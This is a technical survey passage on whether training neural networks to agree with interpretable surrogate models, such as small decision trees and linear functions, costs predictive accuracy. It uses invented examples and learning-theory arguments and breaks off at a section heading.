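# Does Training a Model to Agree with an Interpretable Surrogate Cost Accuracy?

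## What it means to train a model to agree with a simpler one

Machine learning builds a predictive model by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of known examples. A neural network may have thousands or millions of these numbers, called weights, and nobody can follow its arithmetic from a patient's test results to a predicted risk. A small decision tree, which asks a few yes-or-no questions, and a linear function, which adds up a handful of weighted inputs, are both easy to follow but can express far fewer patterns than a network. Since the late 2010s, several research groups have tried to keep the network and still give people something readable by training it with a penalty that grows when a simple model fails to reproduce its outputs. It is an open question whether this penalty makes the network's predictions worse.

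The *predictor* is the flexible model, usually a neural network, whose accuracy could fall when it is trained to agree with a simpler one. The *surrogate* is that simpler model, which researchers fit to the predictor's outputs rather than to the true outcomes. *Fidelity* is how closely the surrogate reproduces those outputs.

### An example with ten patients

Suppose a hospital has a network that estimates the probability that a discharged patient will return within a month. The table shows ten patients who were not in the network's training data. All the numbers are invented.

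| Patient | Age | Earlier admissions | Network's output | Tree's output | Returned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | no |
| B | 62 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 | no |
| C | 47 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | no |
| D | 79 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | no |
| E | 58 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.30 | no |
| F | 83 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | yes |
| G | 45 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.70 | yes |
| H | 49 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.70 | yes |
| I | 71 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.70 | yes |
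| J | 38 | 3 | 0.85 | 0.70 | no |

The surrogate is a tree with a single split. To fit it, an analyst tries every cut-off on age and on earlier admissions and keeps the one that best separates the network's outputs into a high group and a low group. Here, the best split is between patients with two or more earlier admissions and those with fewer. For each patient, the tree predicts the average of the network's outputs in that patient's group, which is 0.70 for the high group and 0.30 for the low group.

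If an output above 0.5 counts as a prediction of return, the network and the tree agree on eight of the ten patients, all except F and G, so fidelity is 80%. A finer measure is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the two models' outputs, which is 0.042. Replacing the tree's outputs with the real outcomes, 1 for a return and 0 otherwise, gives the network's predictive error, which is 0.162.

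Fidelity and accuracy are different. The network and the tree each get eight outcomes right, but only the network is right about F and only the tree is right about G. If training had moved every network output halfway towards the tree's, the disagreement would fall to about 0.011 and the predictive error to 0.156. If training had moved the outputs all the way, the network would match the tree, with an error of 0.170. In this example, partial agreement reduces the error, but complete agreement increases it. It would be easy to invent ten other patients for whom even moving halfway increases the error.

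An analyst could also fit a one-split tree directly to the last column, without using the network, which would make it a *standalone simple model*. On these patients it would split on admissions in the same way, but its outputs would be 0.75 and 0.17, the shares of patients in each group who actually came back.

### Three routes to a system that people can follow

The most direct option is to use the simple model alone. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues for this in medicine and criminal justice, reasoning that an interpretable model provides its own explanation, which is always faithful to the model.

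Another route is to train the complex model as usual and explain it afterwards. Such a *post-hoc explanation* is often a surrogate, a practice that *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey, traces to work by Craven and Shavlik in the 1990s. But ordinary training does not reward the network for being easy to summarise. *Functional Transparency for Structured Data* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2019) shows a decision tree fitted to an ordinarily trained network that predicts properties of molecules. Each split of the tree filters out a single molecule, so the tree conveys no general rule. Rudin points out that a surrogate that agrees with the model 90% of the time gives a wrong explanation the other 10%, and a user cannot tell which cases those are. In the table, the tree misdescribes the network for F and G.

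The remaining route is to penalise the complex model during training. *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (Plumb, Perer and colleagues, 2019) presents its version as a middle way between models that are interpretable by design, which restrict the analyst to certain model families, and post-hoc methods, which offer no remedy when the explanation is poor. A penalty lets the analyst choose any architecture and still have some control over the quality of the explanation.

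Rudin argues against post-hoc explanation partly on the grounds that if a surrogate matched the network perfectly on every input, nobody would need the network. The same argument applies to a network penalised for disagreeing with its surrogate. Such a network is therefore useful only where agreement is incomplete, or where the surrogate changes from one part of the data to another.

### The training objective and two kinds of penalty

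Nearly all of these methods minimise a sum of the same shape:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)\;+\;\lambda\,R(f)$$

Here $f$ is the predictor, $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the inputs and true outcome of training case $i$, and $L$ is the ordinary prediction loss, such as squared error. $R(f)$ is the *agreement penalty*, which grows as the predictor becomes harder for a surrogate to approximate. The *penalty strength* λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the prediction loss. Setting λ to zero gives the *unregularised model*, the same network trained without the penalty. The penalty cannot lower the best attainable prediction loss on the training cases, because the unregularised model is trained to minimise only that loss, so any gain in accuracy has to appear on new cases.

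Researchers have filled in $R(f)$ in two ways. One fixes how simple the surrogate must be and measures the disagreement that remains:

$$R(f)=\min_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\;\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B} d\big(f(x),\,g(x)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the family of permitted surrogates, such as all linear functions, $B$ is the set of inputs on which the surrogate must fit, and $d$ measures the gap between two outputs. Lee and colleagues compute this quantity around each training case and add up the results. They call the surrogate a "witness" and describe training as a cooperative game between witness and predictor. Plumb and colleagues do much the same for tables of numbers. They draw random inputs near each training case, run them through the network, fit a linear function to the outputs by least squares, and penalize the network by the average squared error of that fit. For the ten patients and a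 one-split tree, the penalty would be the 0.042 computed above.

The other kind of penalty holds faithfulness fixed and measures how large the surrogate has to be. In *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) develop an idea that first appeared in *Beyond Sparsity* (2017). They fit a decision tree that accurately reproduces the network's yes-or-no predictions, then penalize the network for the tree's average path length, which is the mean number of splits an input passes through. A tree that matches the network on all ten patients needs three splits. The first is on whether a patient has two or more admissions. The other two separate F from the low group by age and G from the high group by its four admissions. Every patient passes through two splits, so the penalty is 2, compared with 1 for the unfaithful one-split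 tree.

A network that gives every patient the same output avoids both penalties, because any kind of surrogate can match a constant perfectly and a decision tree needs no splits to do so. Only the prediction loss discourages this useless solution, so a fidelity score means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

### Global, regional and local surrogates

The set $B$ in the formula can cover all the data or a small part of it, and the drop in accuracy may depend heavily on which. A *global surrogate* is one simple model for every input. A person can read it once and know the whole approximate logic, but a small tree or a single linear function poorly approximates most functions worth training a network on.

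*Regional surrogates* relax the requirement that the model agree with one simple tree by using a separate tree for each group of inputs. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Black Box Models* (2019) proposes having an expert divide the inputs into meaningful groups in advance. Wu and colleagues give the example of intensive care, where doctors do not expect the same rules to hold for surgical and non-surgical patients.

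A *local surrogate* has to match the predictor only in the *neighbourhood* of one input, such as the few time steps on either side of a measurement or slightly altered versions of one patient's record. The predictor can then be complicated overall but simple within each neighbourhood. However, readers may not know how far from that input an explanation still holds. Wu and colleagues object that a local explanation for one patient is not guaranteed to hold for a similar patient. In their review *Context-Adaptive Inference*, Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to state how they define the neighbourhood and on what fraction of test cases the local fit is acceptable. The penalty also has no effect if the neighbourhood contains too few points. In one dimension, for example, a straight line passes exactly through any two points, so a neighbourhood of two points does not constrain the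 predictor.

A network that exactly matches a linear surrogate in a neighbourhood of every point must be linear everywhere, as Lee and colleagues note. Suppose a function of one variable is exactly a straight line on every interval of length two. It follows some line from 0 to 2 and some line from 1 to 3. Both lines match the function between 1 and 2, so they must be the same line. Repeating this argument on further overlapping intervals extends that line over the whole range. The same holds for shorter intervals. For example, the absolute value of $x$ is straight around every point except zero, but no line fits it on any interval around zero. Any bend in the predictor violates the requirement somewhere, so a local linear penalty is useful only when enforced approximately. Separate regions with no overlap avoid this problem because the surrogate in each region can be chosen independently.

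### The belief that interpretability costs accuracy

Many researchers expect such a penalty to reduce accuracy because they believe that interpretability and accuracy generally conflict. In August 2016, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for research proposals from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, asserted an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability. It placed deep learning at the accurate but opaque extreme and decision trees at the explainable but less accurate one. The next day, in a slide presentation for applicants also titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the programme's manager, Gunning (2016), plotted a dozen or so learning techniques by prediction accuracy and explainability, in a chart that has become the emblem of this belief.

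The slide labels the chart "notional", and Rudin criticises it because it is not based on data and its axes have no units. She adds that a fair version would be hard to draw, since it might end up comparing a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018. In her own work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while being able to interpret the results and repair the data brought significant improvements. DARPA did not treat the tension as a law. Its programme aimed to find techniques that explain more while keeping performance high, and when Gunning and Aha republished the chart in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* in 2019, they wrote only that there "seems to be" such a tension.

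*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey that shares its title with the DARPA documents, takes a position between these two. It accepts that complex models are not inherently more accurate, particularly on well-structured data with good features, but says there is a trade-off when the function to be learned needs the extra flexibility. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, give a more general reason to think that a simpler model can be just as accurate. On many real tasks, numerous models reach nearly the same accuracy by different means, so one can choose among them on other grounds. Wu and colleagues start from the same premise about neural networks. If training can produce many equally good networks, a penalty might steer it to one that a small tree can describe. Whether such a network exists for a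 given dataset has to be tested.

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) reproduce the DARPA chart in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* and cite work on both sides of the dispute, which they found largely informal. Even if the chart were based on measurements, it would be poor evidence about the agreement penalty, because it compares different kinds of model, while the penalty changes a network without turning it into another kind of model.

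### What "no loss of accuracy" can mean

A claim that the penalty costs nothing needs a point of comparison, and the literature uses three.

Comparing against the unregularised model isolates the penalty's effect on a given network. Plumb and colleagues make this comparison when they report that their penalty slightly improves test accuracy over the same kind of network trained normally. This is the most direct way to read the question, but it makes the penalty look better than it is if the normally trained network was overfitted, meaning that it had learned accidents of its training data, because almost any regularisation would then have helped.

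Comparing a method with another regulariser at equal simplicity is different from comparing it with an unregularised network. Standard training often includes an L1 or L2 penalty, which grows with the absolute or squared size of the network's weights and also tends to smooth its behaviour. Wu and colleagues test which penalty leaves the network more accurate once the tree that describes it has shrunk to a given size. The phrase "without sacrificing predictive power" in their abstract refers to this comparison with L1 and L2, and a method can do better than both while still being much less accurate than the unregularised network.

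Comparing the penalised network with a simple model trained directly on the outcomes tests whether the network is worth using. If a decision tree trained this way predicts as well as the network, the tree is the better choice, because its own rules show exactly how it makes predictions, without a surrogate.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that an unregularised network scores 0.86, the penalised network 0.83, a standalone tree 0.79, and a network under an L2 penalty 0.75 at the same tree size. The penalised network scores higher than the tree and the L2 network, but 0.03 lower than the unregularised one. How the researchers chose λ also matters. If they tried several values, including zero, and kept the most accurate, a reported loss would be little more than noise.

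When the outcome is yes or no, scores like these are usually AUC values. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the table, four patients returned and six did not, which makes 24 pairs of one patient who returned and one who did not. The network ranks 21 of these pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.875. The one-split tree predicts as many outcomes correctly as the network, but it has only two possible outputs, so many pairs are tied. With each tie counted as half, its AUC is 0.79. Part of a network's AUC lead over a small tree can therefore come solely from its wider range of distinct outputs.

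For numerical outcomes, the usual measure is mean squared error, which is better when lower and depends on the outcome's units. Plumb and colleagues rescale every numerical outcome to an average of zero and a variance of one, so always guessing the average gives an error of about 1. This makes a change of 0.01 or 0.1 easier to judge.

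## When learning theory predicts a loss of accuracy and when a gain

Statistical learning theory studies how well a model fitted to a limited sample will predict new cases. Dziugaite and colleagues use it to analyse how requiring interpretability affects accuracy, without defining interpretability. They begin with a set $\mathcal{H}$ of candidate models, such as every network of a given size, and assume only that someone can judge whether each candidate is interpretable. The interpretable candidates form a subset $\mathcal{H}_I$, and requiring interpretability means searching $\mathcal{H}_I$ instead of $\mathcal{H}$.

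If the candidates are decision trees, the subset might contain those below a certain depth. If they are image classifiers, it might contain those whose most influential image regions make sense to a panel of people. Dziugaite and colleagues also give the example relevant to the agreement penalty, where $\mathcal{H}_I$ contains every candidate that a simple surrogate approximates well, meaning that $R(f)$ stays below some tolerance $\tau$. Most of the analysis assumes only that $\mathcal{H}_I$ is a subset of $\mathcal{H}$, so it covers all these examples.

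### Approximation error and estimation error

Let $\mathrm{err}(f)$ be the probability that a model $f$ misclassifies a new case, $f^*$ the best candidate in the set, and $\hat f$ the candidate that training actually selects. The error of the selected model has two parts:

$$\mathrm{err}(\hat f)=\underbrace{\mathrm{err}(f^*)}_{\text{approximation error}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{err}(\hat f)-\mathrm{err}(f^*)}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

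*Approximation error* is the part of the error that would remain even with unlimited data. Restricting the search to $\mathcal{H}_I$ raises it or leaves it unchanged, because the best member of a subset cannot be better than the best member of the whole set.

*Estimation error* is the extra error that comes from choosing on the evidence of a finite sample. Suppose the learner picks the candidate with the fewest mistakes on the training cases, a rule called empirical risk minimisation. Write $\mathrm{err}_S(f)$ for a model's error on the training sample, and $G$ for the largest gap between training error and true error among all the candidates. Then

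$$\mathrm{err}(\hat f)\;\le\;\mathrm{err}_S(\hat f)+G\;\le\;\mathrm{err}_S(f^*)+G\;\le\;\mathrm{err}(f^*)+2G$$

The middle step holds because $\hat f$ has the lowest training error of any candidate. Estimation error is therefore at most $2G$. The restriction leaves fewer candidates that could have a large gap, so $G$ either falls or stays the same.

$G$ depends on the amount of training data and the capacity of the set. A standard measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the candidates can label in every possible combination. For example, rules of the form "predict return if the patient has at least $k$ earlier admissions" have VC dimension 1. For any one patient, some values of $k$ predict return and others predict no return, but no $k$ predicts return for a patient with one earlier admission and no return for a patient with three. With high probability,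 $G$ is at most a constant times roughly $\sqrt{d/m}$, where $d$ is the VC dimension and $m$ is the number of training cases.

The restriction lowers an upper limit on estimation error, but estimation error itself may not fall. Suppose three candidates misclassify 0%, 10% and 20% of cases. With a hundred training cases, a learner choosing among all three will almost certainly pick the perfect one and have no estimation error. A learner restricted to the other two will occasionally pick the worse of them.

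### How the balance depends on the amount of data

The restriction raises the total error if it adds more approximation error than the estimation error it removes, and lowers it if it adds less. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the total error is the approximation error plus $\sqrt{d/m}$, ignoring constants. The full set has an approximation error of 0.10 and a capacity $d$ of 100. The interpretable subset has an approximation error of 0.15 and a capacity of 4.

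| Training cases | Error, all candidates | Error, interpretable candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30 | 0.15 + 0.04 = 0.19 |
| 25,600 | 0.10 + 0.0625 = 0.1625 | 0.15 + 0.0125 = 0.1625 |
| 250,000 | 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12 | 0.15 + 0.004 = 0.154 |

The same restriction improves accuracy on a small dataset and harms it on a large one. The break-even point also depends on the gap in approximation error. If the subset's approximation error were 0.125 instead of 0.15, the gap would be half as large and the break-even point would be 102,400 cases, four times as many. If the gap were zero, the restricted search would never be less accurate.

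Dziugaite and colleagues add that the capacity that determines estimation error may be much lower than the VC dimension. A set of models can label some conceivable inputs in every possible way and still behave simply on the inputs that actually occur. Unrestricted training then has little estimation error, so restricting the models can reduce it only slightly.

Their other qualification is that estimation error can shrink in proportion to $d/m$, much faster than $\sqrt{d/m}$, when the full set contains a nearly perfect model. Suppose the capacities are the same as before, but the approximation error is 0 for the full set and 0.05 for the subset. At 2,500 cases, the slower formula would give an error of 0.20 for the full set and 0.09 for the subset. At the faster rate, the full set's error is only 0.04, lower than the subset's. The full set then becomes more accurate than the subset at about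 840 cases instead of 25,600. Restricting the search is therefore riskier when a flexible model could predict almost perfectly, even on fairly small datasets.

### A restriction that makes training harder

So far we have assumed that the learner finds the candidate with the lowest training error. In practice it may not, which adds what Dziugaite and colleagues call optimisation error. They use a textbook example to show that requiring a readable model can make this error the main problem, even when a perfect readable model exists.

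The readable models are 3-term DNF (disjunctive normal form) formulas, which have three alternatives, each a list of conditions that must all hold. One such formula might predict that a patient will return if the patient is over 70 and lives alone, or has had two earlier admissions, or has diabetes and takes no insulin. If some formula of this kind fits the data perfectly, a modest sample, growing in proportion to the number $n$ of yes-or-no features, is enough to identify a good one. But no efficient algorithm can find it unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists consider unlikely.

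The problem becomes easy if the learner can give up the readable form. Any such formula is equivalent to a longer list of requirements, each made by taking one condition from each alternative and joining the three with "or". The patient formula becomes four requirements, starting with "over 70, or two earlier admissions, or diabetes". With five conditions in each alternative, it would become 125 requirements. A learner can treat every possible triple of conditions joined this way as a new feature. With $n$ original features there are $(2n)^3$ triples, or 8,000 when $n$ is ten. The learner starts with all of them and deletes each one that is false for a patient who did return. This runs quickly and finds a perfect fit, but it needs a sample that grows with $n^3$, and its output may be too long to read.

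This hardness result does not carry over directly to the agreement penalty, because the penalty does not require the predictor itself to be readable. But gradient descent may still fail to find a penalised network that is both accurate and easy to approximate, even if one exists, and that failure could explain a measured loss of accuracy.

### Many good models, some of them simple

The restriction adds little or no approximation error if the interpretable subset contains a model about as accurate as the best one overall. Semenova, Rudin and Parr have tried to establish when this is likely. They start from the existence of many equally accurate models, which Leo Breiman named the Rashomon effect.

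*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) defines the *Rashomon set* as all candidate models whose training loss is within a small margin $\theta$ of the lowest achievable. The Rashomon ratio is the fraction of all candidates in this set. The paper's simplest theorem assumes that at least one simple model has a true error within $\gamma$ of the best complex model's. The lowest training error among the simple models is then at most the best complex model's true error plus $\gamma$ and a sampling term, which is about 0.012 for 10,000 cases at 95% confidence. Only the corresponding lower limit depends on the number of simple models, and only through the logarithm of that number.

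Such a simple model is more likely to exist when the Rashomon set is large. If the simple models were a random sample from 100,000 complex ones, and 1% of the complex ones were good, 526 simple models would be enough for the guarantee to hold with 99% probability. If only 0.1% were good, it would take 5,156. Because nobody chooses simple models at random, Semenova and colleagues also prove a theorem with two more realistic conditions: every model in the Rashomon set must have a simple model close to it, and a small change in a model must cause only a small change in its loss. Under these conditions, the number of accurate simple models is at least the number of well-separated models that fit inside the Rashomon set.

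The condition that simple models lie close to complex ones is hard to meet. *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (Bressan et al., 2024) studies approximating a yes-or-no function by combining basic questions, as a small decision tree does. It proves that every such function falls into exactly one of three groups. Functions in the first group cannot be approximated to arbitrary accuracy from the given questions. Those in the second can, but no general formula limits how large the combination must grow as the required accuracy rises. For those in the third, a single fixed size is enough for every level of accuracy and every distribution of inputs. The best predictor for a given dataset is not guaranteed to belong to the third group.

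An analyst also cannot compute the true Rashomon set, because it depends on errors over the whole population. Semenova and colleagues suggest an indirect sign that the set may be large, which is that several standard algorithms reach similar accuracy on a dataset without overfitting. A search for an accurate simple model is then more likely to succeed.

If a small tree is almost as accurate as the best network, networks that closely match the tree are accurate too, so a penalty for disagreeing with a global surrogate need not reduce accuracy much. But the tree alone would then be the better choice. With local surrogates, a large Rashomon set might include a predictor that is nearly linear around most inputs, even when every standalone simple model performs poorly. The theorems do not establish how often this happens, because they compare simple models with complex ones and do not address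 models that are simple only locally.

### Noisy outcomes

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes a reason why Rashomon sets are often large. Many outcomes in medicine, lending and criminal justice are partly random, and the paper argues that this randomness leads analysts towards simple models.

The argument begins with wrong labels, which make training error a less reliable guide to true error by raising the variance of a model's mistakes. If a model misclassifies 10% of cases and each label then flips with probability 0.2, the model appears wrong on 26% of cases, and the variance roughly doubles, from 0.09 to 0.19. An analyst who checks models on held-out data notices the resulting overfitting and switches to a simpler class of models. Good models make up a larger fraction of simpler classes, so an even simpler good model is more likely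 to exist.

The researchers tested several steps of this argument. When they added label noise to four datasets, cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest, selected shallower decision trees. Across 19 datasets, the Rashomon ratio was higher for simpler trees and linear models. Flipping up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets increased the number of trees in the Rashomon set on average. They note that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mainly on such experiments, not on tight mathematical bounds.

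Noise also narrows the gap in approximation error. When each label flips with probability $\rho$, the difference between two models' error rates is multiplied by $1-2\rho$. In the illustration above, 20% noise would reduce the gap from 0.05 to 0.03. Even if estimation error stayed the same, the interpretable subset would keep its advantage up to about 71,000 training cases instead of 25,600.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, concludes from this work that accuracy and simplicity generally do not conflict on noisy tabular data. She cites Bruce Hoadley, who built credit-scoring models at Fair Isaac and wrote a comment on Breiman's 2001 paper. Hoadley found that all his models using between 27 and 36 characteristics of an applicant performed equally well on test data, and that his scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000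 weights. Breiman considered this an exception, but Rudin considers it the norm.

She says the claim may not apply to the same extent where the input determines the answer, as in recognising a chair in a photograph, and that large neural networks dominate image and language tasks of this kind. This fits the earlier calculation, in which restricting the search lost more accuracy when a flexible model could be almost perfect. Simple models can still do well on data with little noise, however. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives the example of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on which almost any method does well.

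Rudin's "simple" models include optimised decision trees and generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each input. She considers linear models too simple for most of these problems because, for example, risk rarely rises in a straight line with age. Linear functions are among the most common surrogates, so her argument gives little reason to expect that a network can agree with one globally without losing accuracy.

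Recent comparisons on tabular data suggest that the loss of accuracy from using a simple model is often small but not always zero. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the most accurate black-box model reaches an AUC of 0.917, against 0.900 for an additive model fitted directly to the outcomes. *XNNTab* (2025) reports that its neural network, which is designed to be interpretable, outperforms standard interpretable models on nearly all the datasets tested. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compares sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and finds a consistent ranking on tasks with numerical outcomes, so the result of a comparison depends on which simple model the researchers choose. The "interpretability tax" it reports is longer training for methods that optimise directly for sparse models. None of these comparisons tests an agreement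 penalty.

### How far the theory applies to a penalised network

Network training is not exact empirical risk minimisation, because gradient descent may stop before reaching the lowest training error and different starting weights lead to different solutions. A penalty could even lead the search to a solution with a lower training loss than the unregularised model's. The limit on estimation error is also a worst case over every candidate model. It is usually too loose to be informative for a network with more weights than training cases, yet such networks often predict new cases well. The penalty may then have much less estimation error to remove than the formula suggests.

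A penalty is also different from a constraint. In the theory, a candidate is either allowed or forbidden, while the penalty lets the predictor disagree with its surrogate at a price. If training finds the exact minimum of the penalised objective, the result also has the lowest prediction loss among all predictors with an equal or smaller penalty. Any better one would have had a lower total. The reverse does not hold, because some solutions of the constrained problem are not optimal for any value of λ. Suppose that only three networks are available:

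| Network | Prediction loss | Agreement penalty |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Q | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| R | 0.20 | 0.00 |

An analyst who requires a penalty of at most 0.05 would choose Q. But no value of λ selects Q, because the penalised objective is lowest for P when λ is below 1.25 and for R when λ is above it. The prediction loss therefore jumps from 0.10 to 0.20 as λ passes 1.25. *Learning with Explanation Constraints* (Pukdee, Sam and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that, for models such as neural networks, the penalised version need not solve the constrained problem.

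Pukdee and colleagues study a related method, in which people or other models specify in advance what a model's explanations should look like. Their limit on the error has the same two parts. Constraints reduce estimation error by shrinking the set of candidate models, but constraints that are too strict exclude every good model. For linear models with 100 input variables and data spread evenly over a sphere, requiring the weights to point within about 11 degrees of a known direction reduces the capacity term to roughly a fifth of its unconstrained size. The same reduction from data alone would take about 22 times as many cases.

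That saving depends on knowing the right direction. An agreement penalty doesn't identify that direction, because the surrogate can change to match the predictor. A linear surrogate can match any linear predictor perfectly, so the penalty rules out none of them. The penalty only adds the assumption that a simple model can approximate the true pattern. This helps when the assumption is roughly correct and the network has too little data to learn the pattern alone.

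Pukdee and colleagues also show that agreement on a sample does not ensure equal agreement on new cases. When violation is measured from 0 to 1, their guarantee allows average violation on new cases to exceed the sample average by a term that reflects the capacity of the set, plus a sampling term. With 1,000 checked inputs and 95% confidence, the sampling term alone is about 0.05.

The usual guarantee also applies only to an interpretable set fixed before anyone sees the training sample. Dziugaite and colleagues leave open the case where the set depends on the sample. In an extreme example, an analyst could find a network that has memorised the sample and declare it the only interpretable one. The set would have minimal capacity because it has a single member, but the network could still fail badly on new cases.

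Agreement penalties create a milder form of this dependence. Lee et al. and Plumb et al. place their neighbourhoods around the training cases, so the training inputs affect which predictors count as easy to approximate. The penalty does not use the outcomes, so an analyst could remove the dependence by computing the penalty on separate inputs without known outcomes.

### Choosing λ on validation data

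Since theory cannot predict whether a given penalty will help, analysts usually train a network for each of several values of λ and keep the one with the lowest error on validation data, which are cases set aside from training. If zero is among the values, the selected network cannot do worse than the unregularised model on the validation cases, though it can still do worse on new ones.

Suppose that there are $K$ values of λ and $v$ validation cases. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the validation error of every network is within

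$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2v}}$$

of its true error. The selected network's true error is then at most $2\varepsilon$ above that of the unregularised model, because chance can make one look better by $\varepsilon$ and the other look worse by the same amount. For ten values of λ and 95% confidence, this limit is about 0.11 with 1,000 validation cases and 0.011 with 100,000. Typical losses are smaller, since networks trained on the same data tend to make many of the same mistakes.

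An analyst can still easily choose the wrong network. Suppose an unregularised network has a true error of 0.15 and a penalised one 0.16, and they disagree on 20 of 200 validation cases. On each disagreement, the penalised network has a 45% chance of being correct. About a quarter of the time, it will be right on at least 11 of the 20, and the analyst will select it even though it is worse.

*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) measured how often this happens when researchers tune a model's settings. The study reanalysed several large collections of tuning runs, leaving out those in which tuning offered almost no improvement on test data. In about 60% of the remaining runs, the final choice was as good on test data as any earlier leading choice. In about 10%, it was worse than the default or first setting tried. The problem varied widely between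 collections, and Schneider and colleagues consider it a particular concern for small datasets. Most of these runs searched over many settings, so the rates may not apply to a handful of values for λ. But the decomposition of error suggests that a penalty is most likely to help on small datasets, where it is also hardest to confirm the benefit with validation data.

The protection also disappears if the analyst selects λ for any reason other than accuracy. For example, an analyst who wants a readable surrogate may accept a small loss of accuracy in return for closer agreement, and choose the largest λ whose validation error is within, say, 0.01 of the lowest.

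## How a local agreement penalty changes the fitted function

Learning theory treats the penalty as a restriction on which networks training may select, so it gives little information about any one prediction. Lee and colleagues work out the effect of local surrogates on each prediction, assuming the predictor can output any value at any training input. With squared errors and linear surrogates, each penalised prediction is a weighted average of that case's label (its recorded outcome) and the values that nearby surrogates give it. This average is closer to the truth than the label only if a simple function describes the truth reasonably well in that neighbourhood.

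### Three versions of the game

All three versions apply the disagreement measure defined earlier to one neighbourhood at a time. For the neighbourhood $B_i$ of training input $x_i$, let $\hat g_i$ be the surrogate that best matches the predictor $f$, and let $D_i(f)$ be the average squared gap between them.

One version sets a hard limit $\tau$ on this disagreement in every neighbourhood:

$$\min_f\;\sum_i L\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_i(f)\le\tau\ \text{ for every } i$$

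The limit guarantees agreement around every training input. Lee and colleagues warn that the model may lose too much accuracy where the data do not follow the surrogate family, because the limit applies even in the neighbourhood where agreement is hardest to achieve.

The symmetric penalty adds up the disagreement instead, so a few neighbourhoods can disagree strongly if most agree well:

$$\min_f\;\sum_i\Big[L\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)+\lambda\,D_i(f)\Big]$$

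In the asymmetric version, the surrogate still has to fit the whole neighbourhood, but the predictor's penalty counts only the gap at the central input:

$$\min_f\;\sum_i\Big[L\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)+\lambda\big(f(x_i)-\hat g_i(x_i)\big)^2\Big]$$

Training alternates between refitting the surrogates and updating the predictor with the surrogates held fixed. The symmetric game is an ordinary minimisation problem because both steps lower the same objective. Lee and colleagues note that the asymmetric game has no single objective, so they look for an equilibrium, where neither step would change the predictor or the surrogates.

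The reason for the asymmetry is mainly computational and goes back to a workshop paper, *Game-Theoretic Interpretability for Temporal Modeling* (2018). The symmetric penalty pulls each prediction towards the surrogates of every neighbourhood that contains it, which may conflict. Neighbourhoods also get shorter at the ends of a series, which makes parallel computation harder. For squared differences, Lee and colleagues derive an equivalent form of the symmetric penalty that combines all the pulls on a prediction into one number, which removes most of the extra computation.

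The choice of surrogate family can change the predictor's shape without changing how well it fits. In a synthetic example, Lee and colleagues trained one flexible predictor to agree with a straight line and another to agree with a one-split tree. The two predictors looked quite different in the neighbourhood shown, but both had a mean squared error of 1.026.

### The smallest neighbourhood that has any effect

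The penalty has no effect if a neighbourhood contains too few points, as in the earlier example of a straight line through two points. Lee and colleagues call a neighbourhood size *effective* if every predictor outside the surrogate family has a disagreement above zero on at least one set of that many inputs.

Two points are enough for a constant surrogate. A linear surrogate with $d$ adjustable coefficients, including any constant term, needs at least $d+1$, because it can generally match any $d$ outputs exactly. A straight line in one variable with a constant term has $d=2$, so it needs three points. A decision tree of depth $k$ needs at least $2^k+1$ points (nine for depth 3), because it has up to $2^k$ end groups, each with its own output, and two points must share a group only when there are more points than groups.

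The penalty constrains the predictor very little when the neighbourhood has only slightly more points than the surrogate has coefficients. If the predictor's outputs around an input were pure noise, a least-squares fit with $d$ coefficients to $m$ points would account for a fraction $d/m$ of their variance on average. Lee and colleagues use a linear surrogate with nine coefficients for each output in their experiment on vibrating machine bearings. With ten points, the surrogate would account for 90% of the noise, leaving 10% for the penalty to act on. With the 19 points they use, 53% would remain.

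Smaller neighbourhoods can still have an effect in special cases. If a surrogate has ten patient features and a constant term, a neighbourhood normally needs at least 12 points to constrain the predictor. But three patients who differ only in age are enough, because the surrogate can use only age and the constant term to fit them. A small neighbourhood can also have an effect when the surrogate is a tree, because a fitting algorithm that chooses one split at a time may miss a perfect fit.

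The same minimum applies when Plumb and colleagues draw random inputs around each training case. The number of draws must grow with the number of features, and the computation for the least-squares fit grows with the cube of the number of features. They therefore offer a variant that takes less computation. It varies one randomly chosen feature at a time and needs only a few draws.

### The penalised prediction as a weighted average

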